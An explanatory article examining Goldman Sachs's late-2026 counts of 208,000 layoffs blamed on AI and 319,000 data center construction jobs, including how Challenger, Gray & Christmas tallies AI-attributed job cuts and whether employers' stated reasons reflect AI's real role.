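# Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI and 319,000 data center construction jobs

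## The two numbers and the report they come from

In its AI Adoption Tracker of 1 December 2026, the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that US employers blamed on artificial intelligence. It also estimated that employment in the construction industries that build data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022.

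Economists get the first number by adding up announced job cuts for which companies have named AI as a reason. The second number is an estimate. The bank takes the number of jobs in selected construction industries and subtracts the number it would expect if those industries had only kept pace with construction as a whole. The layoff tally covers exactly 42 months, while the construction estimate covers the period "since 2022", which gives a starting year but no month.

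The press paired the two figures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, an article for the business magazine Fortune on 4 December, put both in the headline, joined by "versus". In the text he warned that they are not directly comparable, because the layoff tally leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, while the construction figure is not a headcount and covers work that stops when the building is finished. He still concluded from the gap that AI's biggest measurable effect on hiring so far has come from putting up the hardware. When the article appeared, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government agency that publishes the official job counts, had just reported that US employers had 6,000 fewer jobs on their payrolls in November than in October. Forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

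Other outlets reported the same note differently. Wilkins's *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026), written for the technology site Futurism, gave the layoff total without the construction estimate and treated the 208,000 as jobs already lost. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) was more exact, calling the layoffs "announced" and the construction jobs "estimated". Those two words do the most to keep readers from misreading the figures, but editors cut them first when shortening a headline.

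### The AI Adoption Tracker

The tracker is a recurring note from Goldman Sachs Research, written by Sarah Dong, an economist there, and Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the Global Economics team. Some press accounts credit it to the team of Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist. *How much is AI really replacing jobs?* (Lichtenberg, 2025) does this for the edition on the second quarter of 2025.

Its starting date is unclear. Goldman economists were following AI adoption by mid-2024, when Briggs and his colleague Devesh Kodnani found that 5% of US businesses used AI to produce goods or services, a result Viswanath (2024) reported to managers in *Reality Check*. Dong and Briggs wrote the note with the figures for the first quarter of 2025, according to the financial news service Benzinga. By that July, in the Goldman Sachs podcast *AI’s Impact on Employment* (2025), Briggs was referring to "our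 latest AI adoption tracker" as something listeners might know.

The notes seem to come out about once a quarter, perhaps more often. Two editions covered early 2025, and another followed in December of that year, which LongPort's *The surge in AI adoption among American companies?* summarized for investors. *AI is saving workers up to an hour a day* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered the March 2026 edition, and *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered the one that Goldman released on Friday 29 May. The latest edition is from December 2026.

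Dong and Briggs follow four subjects in the report. For business adoption they use a Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they use AI; a quarter of US establishments now do. For investment they use company spending on AI and the hardware recorded in the national accounts. For productivity they collect academic studies and companies' own accounts of efficiency gains, and average each group separately. The jobs material is the most varied. It includes the layoff tally and the construction estimate, along with job postings that mention AI, unemployment and payroll growth in industries that use AI heavily, and the share of large companies whose executives mention AI and labor together when presenting earnings.

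For a long time Goldman found few layoffs attributed to AI. In an interview that Goldman Sachs published in 2024, Briggs estimated that companies had blamed generative AI for fewer than 20,000 layoffs, less than 0.1% of all job separations in the economy (every quit, layoff and retirement). The edition that Lichtenberg covered in July 2025 contained no recent layoff announcements naming AI as the cause, and the economists found no significant effect on most measures of the labor market. The layoff figures then jumped, and in April 2026 alone companies laid off about 21,900 people in cuts that they explicitly attributed to AI, the highest monthly figure in Goldman's series up to that point. In the December edition Dong wrote that AI's effect on the labor market "has become increasingly visible in recent months", though in research from August, which Wilkins also quoted, Goldman had described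 that effect as confined to a narrow set of industries and workers.

Briggs and Dong, who produced these counts, wrote in an earlier report that they "remain skeptical" that AI will bring large employment reductions over the next decade. According to a summary on Goldman Sachs's website, they expected wide adoption to displace 6–7% of US workers, most of whom would eventually find other work. By July 2026 Briggs had raised his figure to 9%, or about 15 million people over ten years, but he said on a Goldman Sachs podcast that he still expected new jobs to absorb them. Both see AI layoffs as part of the job destruction and creation that always occur in the labor market.

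Most of what the public knows about the December note comes from journalists. Lichtenberg is the source for both headline figures and for the comparison with broader construction trends, while Wilkins relied on what Yahoo Finance had seen of the note. Goldman's public pages support the construction figure with a similar, earlier one. *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), posted on 18 March, reports that exposed construction jobs had increased by 216,000 since 2022. The trend comparison also comes from Goldman itself, since Briggs says on that page that hiring of electrical contractors, heating and cooling contractors and other data center builders had risen "relative to trend".

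In October 2025, Goldman told its own staff to expect another round of job cuts that year as it looked for savings and ways to take advantage of AI, according to a memo seen by Bloomberg News (Fortune, 2025). It also said it would limit hiring. The bank still expected to end the year with more employees than it had at the start. It had 48,300 at the end of September, about 1,800 more than nine months earlier.

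### What a job count can and cannot contain

That last case shows why the vocabulary matters. A firm can cut jobs, name AI in doing so, and still grow.

The broadest measure is payroll employment, the official monthly count of jobs on US employers' payrolls outside farming. The November fall of 6,000 is the net change in this count, meaning the jobs employers added minus those they lost or closed. The gross changes are far larger. On the July podcast, Briggs said the US economy creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys around 29 million. A small net change is therefore a poor guide to how many people had to find new work, or why.

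The 208,000 layoffs over three and a half years equal roughly 0.2% of gross job destruction on that scale. The comparison is crude, because a job can disappear without anyone being laid off, but it gives the order of magnitude.

A layoff is only one way an employer can end up with fewer workers. Suppose a company has 100 people answering customers' calls and brings in an AI system that can handle a fifth of the calls. It might announce 20 layoffs and give AI as the reason, which would add 20 jobs to a tally like Goldman's. Call center staff leave often, so the company could instead shrink to 80 people through attrition, by not replacing the next 20 who leave. Or it may have planned to grow to 120 people and now stays at 100. No one loses a job in that case, but the 20 people it would have hired have to look for work elsewhere.

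Measuring that last loss requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Much of the appeal of layoff announcements is that someone can add them up without one. The construction estimate does need a counterfactual, and Goldman uses the "trend" to estimate how many electricians and cooling contractors would have had work without the data center boom. The 319,000 is only as accurate as that estimate.

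Economists also separate a stock, which is a total at one date, from a flow, which is an amount per month or per year. The number of people employed as electricians today is a stock, and the number contractors hired last month is a flow. Much confusion about AI and jobs comes from comparing a stock with a flow. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (April 2026) estimated that AI had cut monthly payroll growth by roughly 16,000 jobs over the past year. This is a modeled flow, and it is net because it already allows for some jobs that AI helps create. Lichtenberg reported a smaller net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month from the late May tracker, alongside about 9,000 new data center construction jobs a month. Neither monthly figure can be compared with 208,000 or 319,000 without converting it first.

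The 208,000 is a running total of layoffs over 42 months. It still includes someone who was laid off in June 2023 and found a better job that August, so the total can't fall unless Goldman revises its records. The 319,000 is a gap between two levels of employment. It grows when data center contractors add workers faster than the rest of the construction industry, shrinks when they lay workers off, and could fall to zero if the building stopped.

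The table sets out what Lichtenberg reported from the two 2026 editions for which both totals are public.

| Edition of the tracker | AI-attributed layoffs, running total | AI-attributed layoffs in the latest month | Construction jobs above trend since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2026 | 136,000 (through April) | about 21,900 | 212,000 |
| 1 December 2026 | 208,000 (through October) | about 1,200 | 319,000 |
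| Difference | 72,000 | | 107,000 |

The running total rose by 72,000 from May through October, an average of 12,000 a month. October added only about 1,200, a slowdown that the two totals alone don't show.

Goldman's construction figure was slightly higher on its website in March (216,000) than in the late May tracker (212,000), even though its economists then estimated that the industry was gaining about 9,000 jobs a month. The most likely explanation is a revision to either the job counts Goldman started from or the trend it subtracted.

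## What counts as a layoff blamed on AI

An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut that an employer announces and blames at least partly on AI. The tally includes these cuts as soon as they are announced, before anyone has left, and whether or not AI was the real cause. It leaves out cuts that a company describes only as restructuring.

The word "layoff" is loose here too. It ordinarily means the loss of a job because the employer no longer needs the worker. The counts also include job cuts that a company has planned but not yet made, and some cuts made by paying people to leave.

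The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm, which companies hire to help the people they lay off find new work. Its totals for announced job cuts go back to 1989, and it began tracking AI as a reason in 2023. Challenger publishes far more detail than Goldman does, so its method is easier to examine.

### From an announcement to a number

Challenger's monthly report counts corporate layoff announcements and draws on mass-layoff data from state labor departments, according to the exchange operator CME Group (2026). Federal law generally requires larger employers to give states 60 days' notice before they close a site or lay off many people at once. Challenger must also be using companies' public statements, because it reports on plans that run for years, long before a company would have to notify a state.

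Challenger counts planned job cuts in the month the employer announces them. CME Group advises caution with the resulting figures because the report doesn't separate near-term layoffs from later ones. Some of the cuts are workers who will take early retirement or other offers to leave, according to a note in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026), the report for December 2025.

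The firm then assigns each announcement an industry and a place. Its total covers cuts by "U.S.-based employers", which doesn't specify where the jobs are. For the place, Challenger uses the location of the layoff or of the corporate headquarters, depending on which the announcement gives. A place's count can therefore include jobs located elsewhere. The District of Columbia, for example, had 303,778 announced job cuts in 2025, a quarter of the national total. Nearly all of them must have been federal jobs, and most federal employees work elsewhere in the country.

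A similar problem arises when a multinational announces 5,000 cuts worldwide without a breakdown by country. Challenger could count all 5,000 under the state where the company has its headquarters, or estimate the American share. The report contains no rule for this, so some of the jobs in the AI count may be abroad.

The last step is to assign each cut a reason. Challenger's table for 2025 has 28 lines, from "Market/Economic Conditions" to "Natural Disaster", including one for employers that gave no reason (21,918 cuts). The lines add up to 1,206,374, the total number of cuts announced that year, so Challenger counts each job under one reason. When an employer names several, someone at Challenger has to pick one or divide the jobs among them, and the report doesn't explain how. If Challenger counted every cut for which an employer mentioned AI, the AI figure could well be higher, since some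 of those cuts may now be under other reasons.

Challenger's table lists 54,836 job cuts under AI in 2025, or 4.5% of the total. It lists another 20,219 under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". The label suggests that these employers cited new technology without making clear that it was AI, and that Challenger chose not to guess. Counting all of these as AI cuts would raise the 2025 figure by 37%, to 75,055.

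The count depends heavily on the words companies choose. A warehouse company that installs sorting machines with image-recognition software could accurately call them either automation or AI, and its choice could determine which category its layoffs are counted in. If companies have become more willing to use the word "AI" since 2023, that explains part of the rise in the count.

### The count month by month

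Employers cited AI for about 17,000 job cuts in 2023 and 2024 together, 54,836 in 2025, and 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026. The growth was uneven, with more than half of the 2025 cuts announced in October. KRDO, a Colorado television station, reported 17,375 AI-attributed layoffs for the first nine months of 2025, less than 2% of all the cuts employers had announced. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) put the total through November at 54,694, including 6,280 in November, which leaves 31,039 for October. Employers attributed another 142 cuts to AI in December.

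Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 of the 97,006 job cuts they announced in May 2026, more than twice as many as they attributed to economic conditions. That brought the year's total to 87,714, according to *Challenger* (2026), a news article on the May report. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), an article for personnel managers, gives the total through the end of July, which implies 24,999 more cuts in June and July combined.

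| Period | AI-attributed layoffs (Challenger) | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | 17,375 | about 1,900 |
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 31,039 |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 6,280 |
| December 2025 | 142 | 142 |
| January–April 2026 | 49,135 | about 12,300 |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 38,579 |
| June–July 2026 | 24,999 | about 12,500 |
| August–September 2026 | 7,423 | about 3,700 |
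| October 2026 | 1,265 | 1,265 |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 20,992 |

Companies adopt AI gradually but announce job cuts in batches, and one very large employer can account for much of a month's total. A single month in this series is therefore weak evidence of a trend in either direction.

In the Fortune article that made the two Goldman numbers famous, Lichtenberg wrote on 4 December that the layoff count had "gone flat", and compared the May record with October's 1,265, the lowest month of the year. "Flat" is a poor description of a 97% fall, though it does fit Goldman's running total, which barely moved in October. The bigger problem is that he used October's figure when Challenger had published November's the day before.

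Announced job cuts of all kinds rose 71% in November, from 43,994 to 75,321, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 20,992 of the 75,321, or 28%. The same count appears in 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news item from 4 December whose headline gives a 16-fold rise in the AI figure in a month. The Hill also reported the 28%, in a story available as Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

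Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said AI was "back in a big way" after three quiet months. He thought the real change was in which companies cited it. The prominent cases earlier in the year were technology companies such as Block, Snap and Atlassian, but in November they were consumer product makers and insurers. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts for all reasons that month, their highest monthly figure since at least 2012, and insurers announced 5,711, their highest on record.

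Even so, employers blamed more cuts on the economy (25,107) than on AI in November. The economy also leads for the year, with about 155,600 cuts against 142,393 for AI. The economy's total adds November's cuts to the 130,531 that Lichtenberg gave for market and economic conditions, a figure that evidently runs through October.

### Goldman's total and Challenger's

Challenger has counted 214,218 layoffs attributed to AI from 2023 through November. Through October, its count was 193,226, while Goldman's was 208,000, about 14,800 or nearly 8% higher. A longer period can't explain the difference, because Goldman's count starts only in May 2023.

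The earlier edition of Goldman's tracker makes the comparison more interesting.

| | Challenger | Goldman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total through April 2026 | 120,960 | 136,000 | about 15,000 |
| Total through October 2026 | 193,226 | 208,000 | about 14,800 |
| Rise from May through October | 72,266 | 72,000 | |
| October 2026 alone | 1,265 | about 1,200 | |

Over those six months the two counts rose by almost the same amount, so the whole gap between them must date from before May 2026. Two teams that found and judged announcements independently would be unlikely to agree this closely. The simplest explanation is that Goldman's economists take their recent monthly figures from Challenger.

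Goldman's economists do use Challenger's data elsewhere. 卜's *AI就业冲击已初现裂缝* (roughly, "AI's effect on jobs shows its first cracks") summarized a June 2026 Goldman study of AI and employment and credited Challenger with the data on technology companies that blamed AI for layoffs. The economists Manuel Abecasis and Pierfrancesco Mei also used Challenger's data on layoff announcements to judge whether layoffs were rising across the private sector, in research described on the bank's website (Goldman Sachs, 2025).

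The figures for October 2025 don't fit, however. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman's highest month through April 2026 was April itself, with about 21,900 layoffs, but Challenger counted 31,039 in October 2025. If Lichtenberg is right, Goldman counted at least 9,000 fewer than Challenger that October, and must have counted at least 24,000 more in the other months to be 15,000 ahead by the end of April. The two series would then differ much more before May 2026 than their totals suggest.

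Goldman may have added some of the cuts Challenger lists under "Technological Update" to those it lists under AI, but not all of them. Adding the 20,219 from 2025 alone would bring the total through April to about 141,200, well above Goldman's 136,000. Adding cuts would also raise the figure for October 2025, but Goldman's figure for that month seems to be lower than Challenger's AI figure.

Alternatively, Goldman's economists may combine Challenger's data with a list of their own. In late 2025, Goldman economist Ronnie Walker reviewed what managers at nearly all the large American companies in the S&P 500 had told investors about their third quarter. Fortune (2025) reported that AI accounted for a growing share of the layoffs the managers discussed, just above 15%. Adding layoffs found this way could raise Goldman's total, but no public information connects this review to the 208,000.

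The economists may also have edited the data. Abecasis and Mei calculated their results with and without one announcement of warehouse layoffs that they had doubts about. Goldman could have treated a large AI announcement in October 2025 the same way, or spread its layoffs over several months, which would lower October's figure and raise others without changing the total.

None of these explanations has been confirmed. Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that the bank has not shown how it counts these layoffs, and neither its public pages nor the press coverage of the tracker explains the gap.

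A difference of 8% hardly matters for most purposes, but the two counts are probably not independent, which matters more. Lichtenberg noted that Challenger's October figure was close to Goldman's, but Goldman's may be the same figure, rounded. If Goldman's count keeps following Challenger's, the November cuts will raise it to about 229,000.

### Cases that test the definition

Procter & Gamble said in November that it plans to shrink its product-supply workforce, which makes and ships its goods, by 20% to 30% by 2030. It named AI among the reasons, so the plan counts as an AI-attributed layoff under the definition. Estimating the number of layoffs requires deciding which figure in the range to use, which countries to include, whether to subtract workers who would retire or quit before 2030 anyway, and how much of the cut to attribute to AI.

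Challenger doesn't publish the number it entered for Procter & Gamble. In the November figures, cuts in consumer products rose to 16,807, from 2,304 a year earlier. Ohio, Procter & Gamble's home state, had the most cuts of any state, with 15,790, up from 1,380. Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of both increases.

If Challenger put the whole plan under Ohio, it can't have counted more than 15,790 cuts from it. If it also attributed them all to AI, which would fit Andy Challenger's remark about consumer product makers, one company could account for as much as three-quarters of November's AI-attributed layoffs. That would leave only about 5,200 from all other employers, which is more than October's total but well below spring levels. The count also places all the plan's cuts in November 2026, although 15,000 cuts spread evenly over four years would come to about 310 a month.

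**Attrition.** Suppose an insurer announces that it will use AI to handle simple claims and cut 1,000 jobs by not replacing people who leave. The insurer lays nobody off, but it has announced a job cut and named AI, so the cut fits the definition. Challenger would probably count it, since it already includes people who take early retirement. If the insurer made the same reduction without announcing it, neither count would include it.

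Challenger's count seems to include announced cuts that employers later reverse. A company might announce 500 cuts in customer service, find that its AI system handles complaints badly, and keep 200 of the people. Human Resources Director reminded its readers that announced cuts don't always turn into actual job losses. Challenger had counted 71,825 AI-attributed layoffs by the end of 2025. Adding the 142,393 from 2026 gives 214,218, exactly its published total through November, so in those eleven months it subtracted nothing for plans from earlier years that employers had dropped or reduced.

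The count would still include 500 layoffs for the company in the example. If the company announced cuts to the same 200 jobs again two years later, its total would rise to 700, even though the two announcements covered only 500 different jobs. Nobody has published an estimate of how often this happens.

A layoff can result from both AI and weak demand. Chegg, an online education company, announced in October 2025 that it would cut nearly half its workforce. KRDO reported that ChatGPT was reducing demand for Chegg's service, and that Chegg was also investing in AI so that it could run with fewer people. Chegg blamed the "new realities of AI" and a fall in visits from search engines. Challenger lists AI and "Demand Downturn" as separate reasons for layoffs, and Chegg's cuts would fit under either. Under AI, they would look like jobs that software had taken over, even though some of them disappeared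 because customers had left.

That same week, YouTube offered employees voluntary buyouts as part of a restructuring around AI. Challenger's table lists AI, restructuring and buyouts separately, so it is similarly unclear where any resulting departures would be counted.

Employers can also cite AI when they cut jobs to pay for it. Andy Challenger said in April that AI is taking the budget for jobs even where it isn't replacing the jobs themselves. If a company says it laid off 300 people to pay for computing power, the count rises by 300, even though no AI system does any of their work.

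Mixed cases like these could easily change the monthly figures. Market conditions and AI together accounted for 46,099 of November's cuts, or 61%, and a company with falling sales and a new AI system can truthfully give either as the reason. If Challenger had attributed a tenth of the market-conditions cuts to AI instead, the AI figure for the month would have been about 23,500.

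## Whether AI caused the layoffs that employers blame on it

Goldman Sachs and Challenger both count the reasons employers give, so neither count can show whether AI caused the layoffs. Often it isn't clear what an employer is claiming. A company that blames AI for cutting 500 jobs may mean that software now does the work, that managers expect it to do so in a year or two, or that the company needs the money it spent on those wages to pay for AI.

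### What "blamed on AI" can mean

Economists call it substitution when AI does work that a person was paid to do. Oracle, the cloud computing company, claims something like this in its latest annual report, writing that deploying AI across its operations has led to "reductions to our workforce" (quoted in Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*). Investors can sue over false statements in an annual report, so this claim deserves more weight than a remark to a reporter. But Oracle let about 21,000 employees go worldwide in a year, and its statement would be true even if AI had replaced only fifty of them.

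Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 2030 rests on a forecast that nobody can check yet, so the company could be sincere and still be wrong. Andy Challenger said of November's cuts that consumer product makers and insurers were tying AI and automation to "long-term plans for how the work gets done" (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

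Companies may also cut staff to pay for AI. In April 2026, technology companies announced 33,361 job cuts, often citing their spending on AI. Andy Challenger said of these companies, in Blumenfeld's report for that month, that AI was replacing "the money for those roles", whether or not it was replacing the roles themselves. Some technology companies also say they are shifting money from labor to AI, according to CBS News (2026). Mark Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues analyzed hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs that US public companies had made over five years. In *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, Ma (2026) writes that some companies began laying people off before they put large sums into AI, in order to free up the money.

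In such a case AI is a cause of the layoffs in the ordinary sense, since the people would have kept their jobs if the company hadn't wanted to buy AI. But their colleagues take over their work, or nobody does, and the company could afford to hire them back if it later spent less on AI. A reader who sees "208,000 AI layoffs" will probably assume that AI took over the work in every case.

### Why employers might overstate AI's part

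A chief executive who announces layoffs can often choose among several explanations. Citing weak sales makes the company look bad, and admitting that it hired too many people during the pandemic makes its managers look bad. Citing AI suggests that the company is ahead of its competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing", meaning that companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He also said that AI really was displacing some workers, and that he didn't know the proportions (Fortune, 2026).

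Economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) are similarly skeptical. They accept that automation may explain some narrow layoffs, but think companies made others to free up cash for AI or to undo pandemic hiring. Chemical companies cited AI more than any other reason for the 4,975 cuts they announced in the first four months of 2026, but Andy Challenger said that foreign competition was also causing them to cut back.

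Nobody checks which explanation is true, as Human Resources Director pointed out about Challenger's count in October 2026. It also quoted Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, who said of the idea that AI is replacing workers en masse that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". This is a good argument against mass replacement, but a weak one against the employers' explanations. The cuts they blame on AI are such a small fraction of the jobs that disappear in the US each year that national labor data would look much the same even if every employer had told the truth.

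The argument that employers exaggerate also depends on investors responding well to layoffs attributed to AI. Analysts at the research firm Gartner assume that they do. They write in *Forget Layoffs* that the stock market rewards layoffs that come from AI productivity gains, and that technology executives therefore describe their layoffs in those terms. But Ma and his colleagues found that the average return when companies announced such layoffs was close to zero, and that the market's reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases. Goldman analysts found that share prices fell by about 2% on average after layoffs that companies presented as automation or restructuring, according to a summary by Particle News.

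Companies still have an incentive to blame AI, however. Shares fell further when companies spoke of "restructuring" than when they cited AI, so AI may still be the less damaging explanation. Executives also act on how they expect investors to react, and a few companies' shares have jumped.

The same Goldman analysts found that capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips), debt and interest costs grew faster at companies announcing cuts than at others in their industries, while profits grew more slowly. This pattern fits companies cutting jobs to save money or to pay for AI better than it fits companies needing fewer people because AI made them more productive, though productivity gains could take time to reach profits.

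Gartner's analysts judged 79% of "AI layoffs" to be unrelated to AI. But they included layoffs at companies that were moving people and budgets into new AI products and services. Andy Challenger would presumably say that in some of these cases AI took the money for the roles. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a layoff caused by AI, and the 79% can't be used to estimate how many employers are falsely blaming AI.

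### What executives report about their own cuts

Surveys of executives are the most direct evidence of why companies cut jobs, and several suggest that companies do so before AI can do the work. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan, who study how companies use AI, reported thirty times as many job cuts in anticipation of AI as from AI already in use, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*.

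The "thirty times" evidently comes from a survey of more than 1,000 executives. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* reports that 60% had reduced staff in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made large reductions because of AI they had actually put to use. Their ratio is thirty, but it compares cuts of any size with large cuts only, and it counts executives, not jobs. Anticipation could still be a much more common motive than actual use, but by a smaller and unknown factor.

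Another survey seems to contradict this one. Careerminds, a company that helps employers with layoffs, cites a study published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in February 2026, in which nearly 90% of executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia said AI had not affected employment at their organizations over the previous three years. If 60% of companies had cut staff in anticipation of AI, far more than a tenth of executives should have reported an effect. The two surveys may have covered very different companies, or some executives may not count a cut made in anticipation of AI as an effect of AI.

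Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Among companies that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported reducing their workforce. Fortune (2026) reported that they made these cuts whether or not the technology was producing returns. If companies were cutting jobs because AI now did the work, those where AI worked best should have cut more. Large companies cut jobs every year for many reasons, so some of the 80% would have done so without AI.

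Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports on surveys by two consulting firms. In Oliver Wyman's 2026 survey of chief executives, 67% of companies were still mainly planning or testing AI. But in Mercer's survey, 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to lead to at least some reduction in staff within two years.

One can test a company's forecast by seeing whether it hires people back. Careerminds polled 600 human resources professionals whose organizations had made layoffs in the past year, according to *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*. Of those that had made AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had already refilled between a quarter and half of the roles, and another 35.6% had refilled more than half. Over half of the companies found that AI needed more human oversight than they had expected. Other studies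 give a lower rate. TechSpot reports that in some, about a third of the companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some or regretted the decision. None of these surveys shows how many jobs came back. But even the lower rate would mean that AI wasn't ready to take over the work at a substantial minority of these companies.

Executives answered most of these surveys before the summer of 2026, and AI has improved quickly since, so the share of layoffs in which AI does the laid-off workers' work may be higher now.

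### Why employers might understate it

Employers have a reason to avoid blaming layoffs on AI, because people other than their investors hear the explanation. Remaining staff may look for other jobs if they think AI will replace them, and customers and politicians may object. Ma and his colleagues studied millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative after their companies announced AI layoffs. They also found that companies where employees felt worse about AI tended to be less productive.

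In early 2024, the chief executive of the delivery company UPS told investors that new technologies, including AI, had helped make the largest layoffs in the company's history possible. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers, Fortune (2024) reported. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in a public memo that he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce. Yet Amazon attributed its early 2026 layoffs to cutting bureaucracy, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*. That may have been true, but a company trying to hide AI's role in its layoffs could have given the same explanation.

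Asking people in private should reduce the problem. John Graham of Duke University and his coauthors surveyed 750 finance chiefs of US companies, of whom 44% planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026. Their answers, scaled up to the whole economy, came to about 502,000 job cuts, or 0.4% of all jobs. Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, compared this with the roughly 55,000 AI layoffs that employers had announced in 2025. Announcements from the same year are a better comparison. Challenger had counted 142,393 by the end of November 2026, so the finance chiefs' figure is about three and a half times as high.

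Concealment explains at most part of that gap. The finance chiefs were describing plans, and some companies will have changed theirs. Some may have planned to cut jobs by not replacing people who left. Small companies rarely announce layoffs, so a survey can capture cuts that a count of announcements misses. Still, the gap makes it hard to treat the announced total as an upper limit.

In late October 2025, Goldman published a survey of more than 100 of its own investment bankers about how their clients used AI. They reported that 11% of clients were cutting jobs because of AI. Among clients in technology, media and communications, the share was 31%. Of the bankers, 47% said their clients used AI mainly to raise productivity and revenue, and a fifth said mainly to cut costs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs*). In Axios' *AI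 is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)*, Joseph Briggs, one of the two economists behind the tracker, said he saw a "clear skew" toward productivity and revenue.

The bankers expected the cuts to come later. They predicted clients would reduce headcount by 4% over the following year and by 11% over three years, with the deepest cuts (14%) at financial institutions.

The survey is useful because bankers know things about their clients that the public doesn't. But bankers also help those clients raise money, so they may hear the explanation for layoffs that is meant for investors. The survey also doesn't measure how many jobs the clients cut, so 11 percent of clients could account for a small or large share of all layoffs.

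### The New York form

In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask about automation on the notice that employers must file before mass layoffs. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then name the technology. In the first year or so, the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and no employer had ticked the box, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) still found no such notice when it reviewed the first year's filings in May, and Giella repeated the finding in December.

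Employers nationwide cited AI for 4.5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025. The same share of the New York workers would be only about 1,300 people. One or two big companies could account for all of them, so their absence might be partly due to chance.

Lawyers have identified several reasons employers might leave the box blank. National Law Review notes that New York's legislature never changed the law behind the form, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only reason for the layoffs. Sarah Rodehorst, whose company Onwards HR makes software for managing layoffs, pointed to the "real reputational risk" of blaming AI, in an interview excerpted in the company's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

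The simplest explanation is that most of the employers were telling the truth. In August 2025, the New York Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, surveyed businesses in New York and northern New Jersey. Their use of AI had risen notably, but very few reported layoffs because of it. The bank publishes only combined results, so firms could report AI layoffs with little risk to their reputations. This makes it less likely that many employers who left the box blank had laid people off because of AI, at least in 2025.

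Still, employers mentioned AI most often to investors, the audience most likely to welcome it. AI's share was just over 15% in Ronnie Walker's review of the layoffs that S&P 500 managers discussed with investors. It was 4.5% in Challenger's count of public announcements for 2025, or about 6% without the mostly federal cuts in the District of Columbia, and zero on the New York form. These are different groups of employers, and big companies adopt AI faster than most, so the comparison is only suggestive.

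In *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs*, Lichtenberg (2025) reports that Walker also found that companies discussing AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply in 2025 than other companies. This suggests that the talk reflected real changes in hiring. But companies that often mentioned tariffs had also cut openings disproportionately, and some said they would respond to higher costs by hiring less or investing in AI. A company under pressure might therefore cut openings and talk about AI even if AI had not replaced anyone. Walker found no link between AI and employment across the whole economy.

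Official forms may begin to provide better evidence. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law requiring employers to disclose in their layoff notices when AI or other automated technology caused a mass layoff, according to the employment law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The law takes effect in July 2027, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. A Connecticut law with a similar aim took effect in October. Both requirements come from new legislation, unlike the New York form, so employers will find it harder to treat the question as optional.

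### The case of Block

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced on 26 February 2026 that it would cut more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus jobs. Kurtenbach (2026) reported that its shares rose by over 20% before the market opened the next day. If Challenger listed all the cuts under AI, Block accounts for about 8% of the layoffs attributed to AI in the first four months of the year.

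Jack Dorsey, Block's chief executive, told staff in a note reproduced by NewsX that the company was "already seeing" AI tools, together with "smaller and flatter teams", make a new way of working possible. This is a claim about the present, and Block was already using AI tools, including Goose, which it had built itself. But Dorsey credited the smaller teams as well as the AI, and he didn't identify the work that AI had taken over from 4,000 people.

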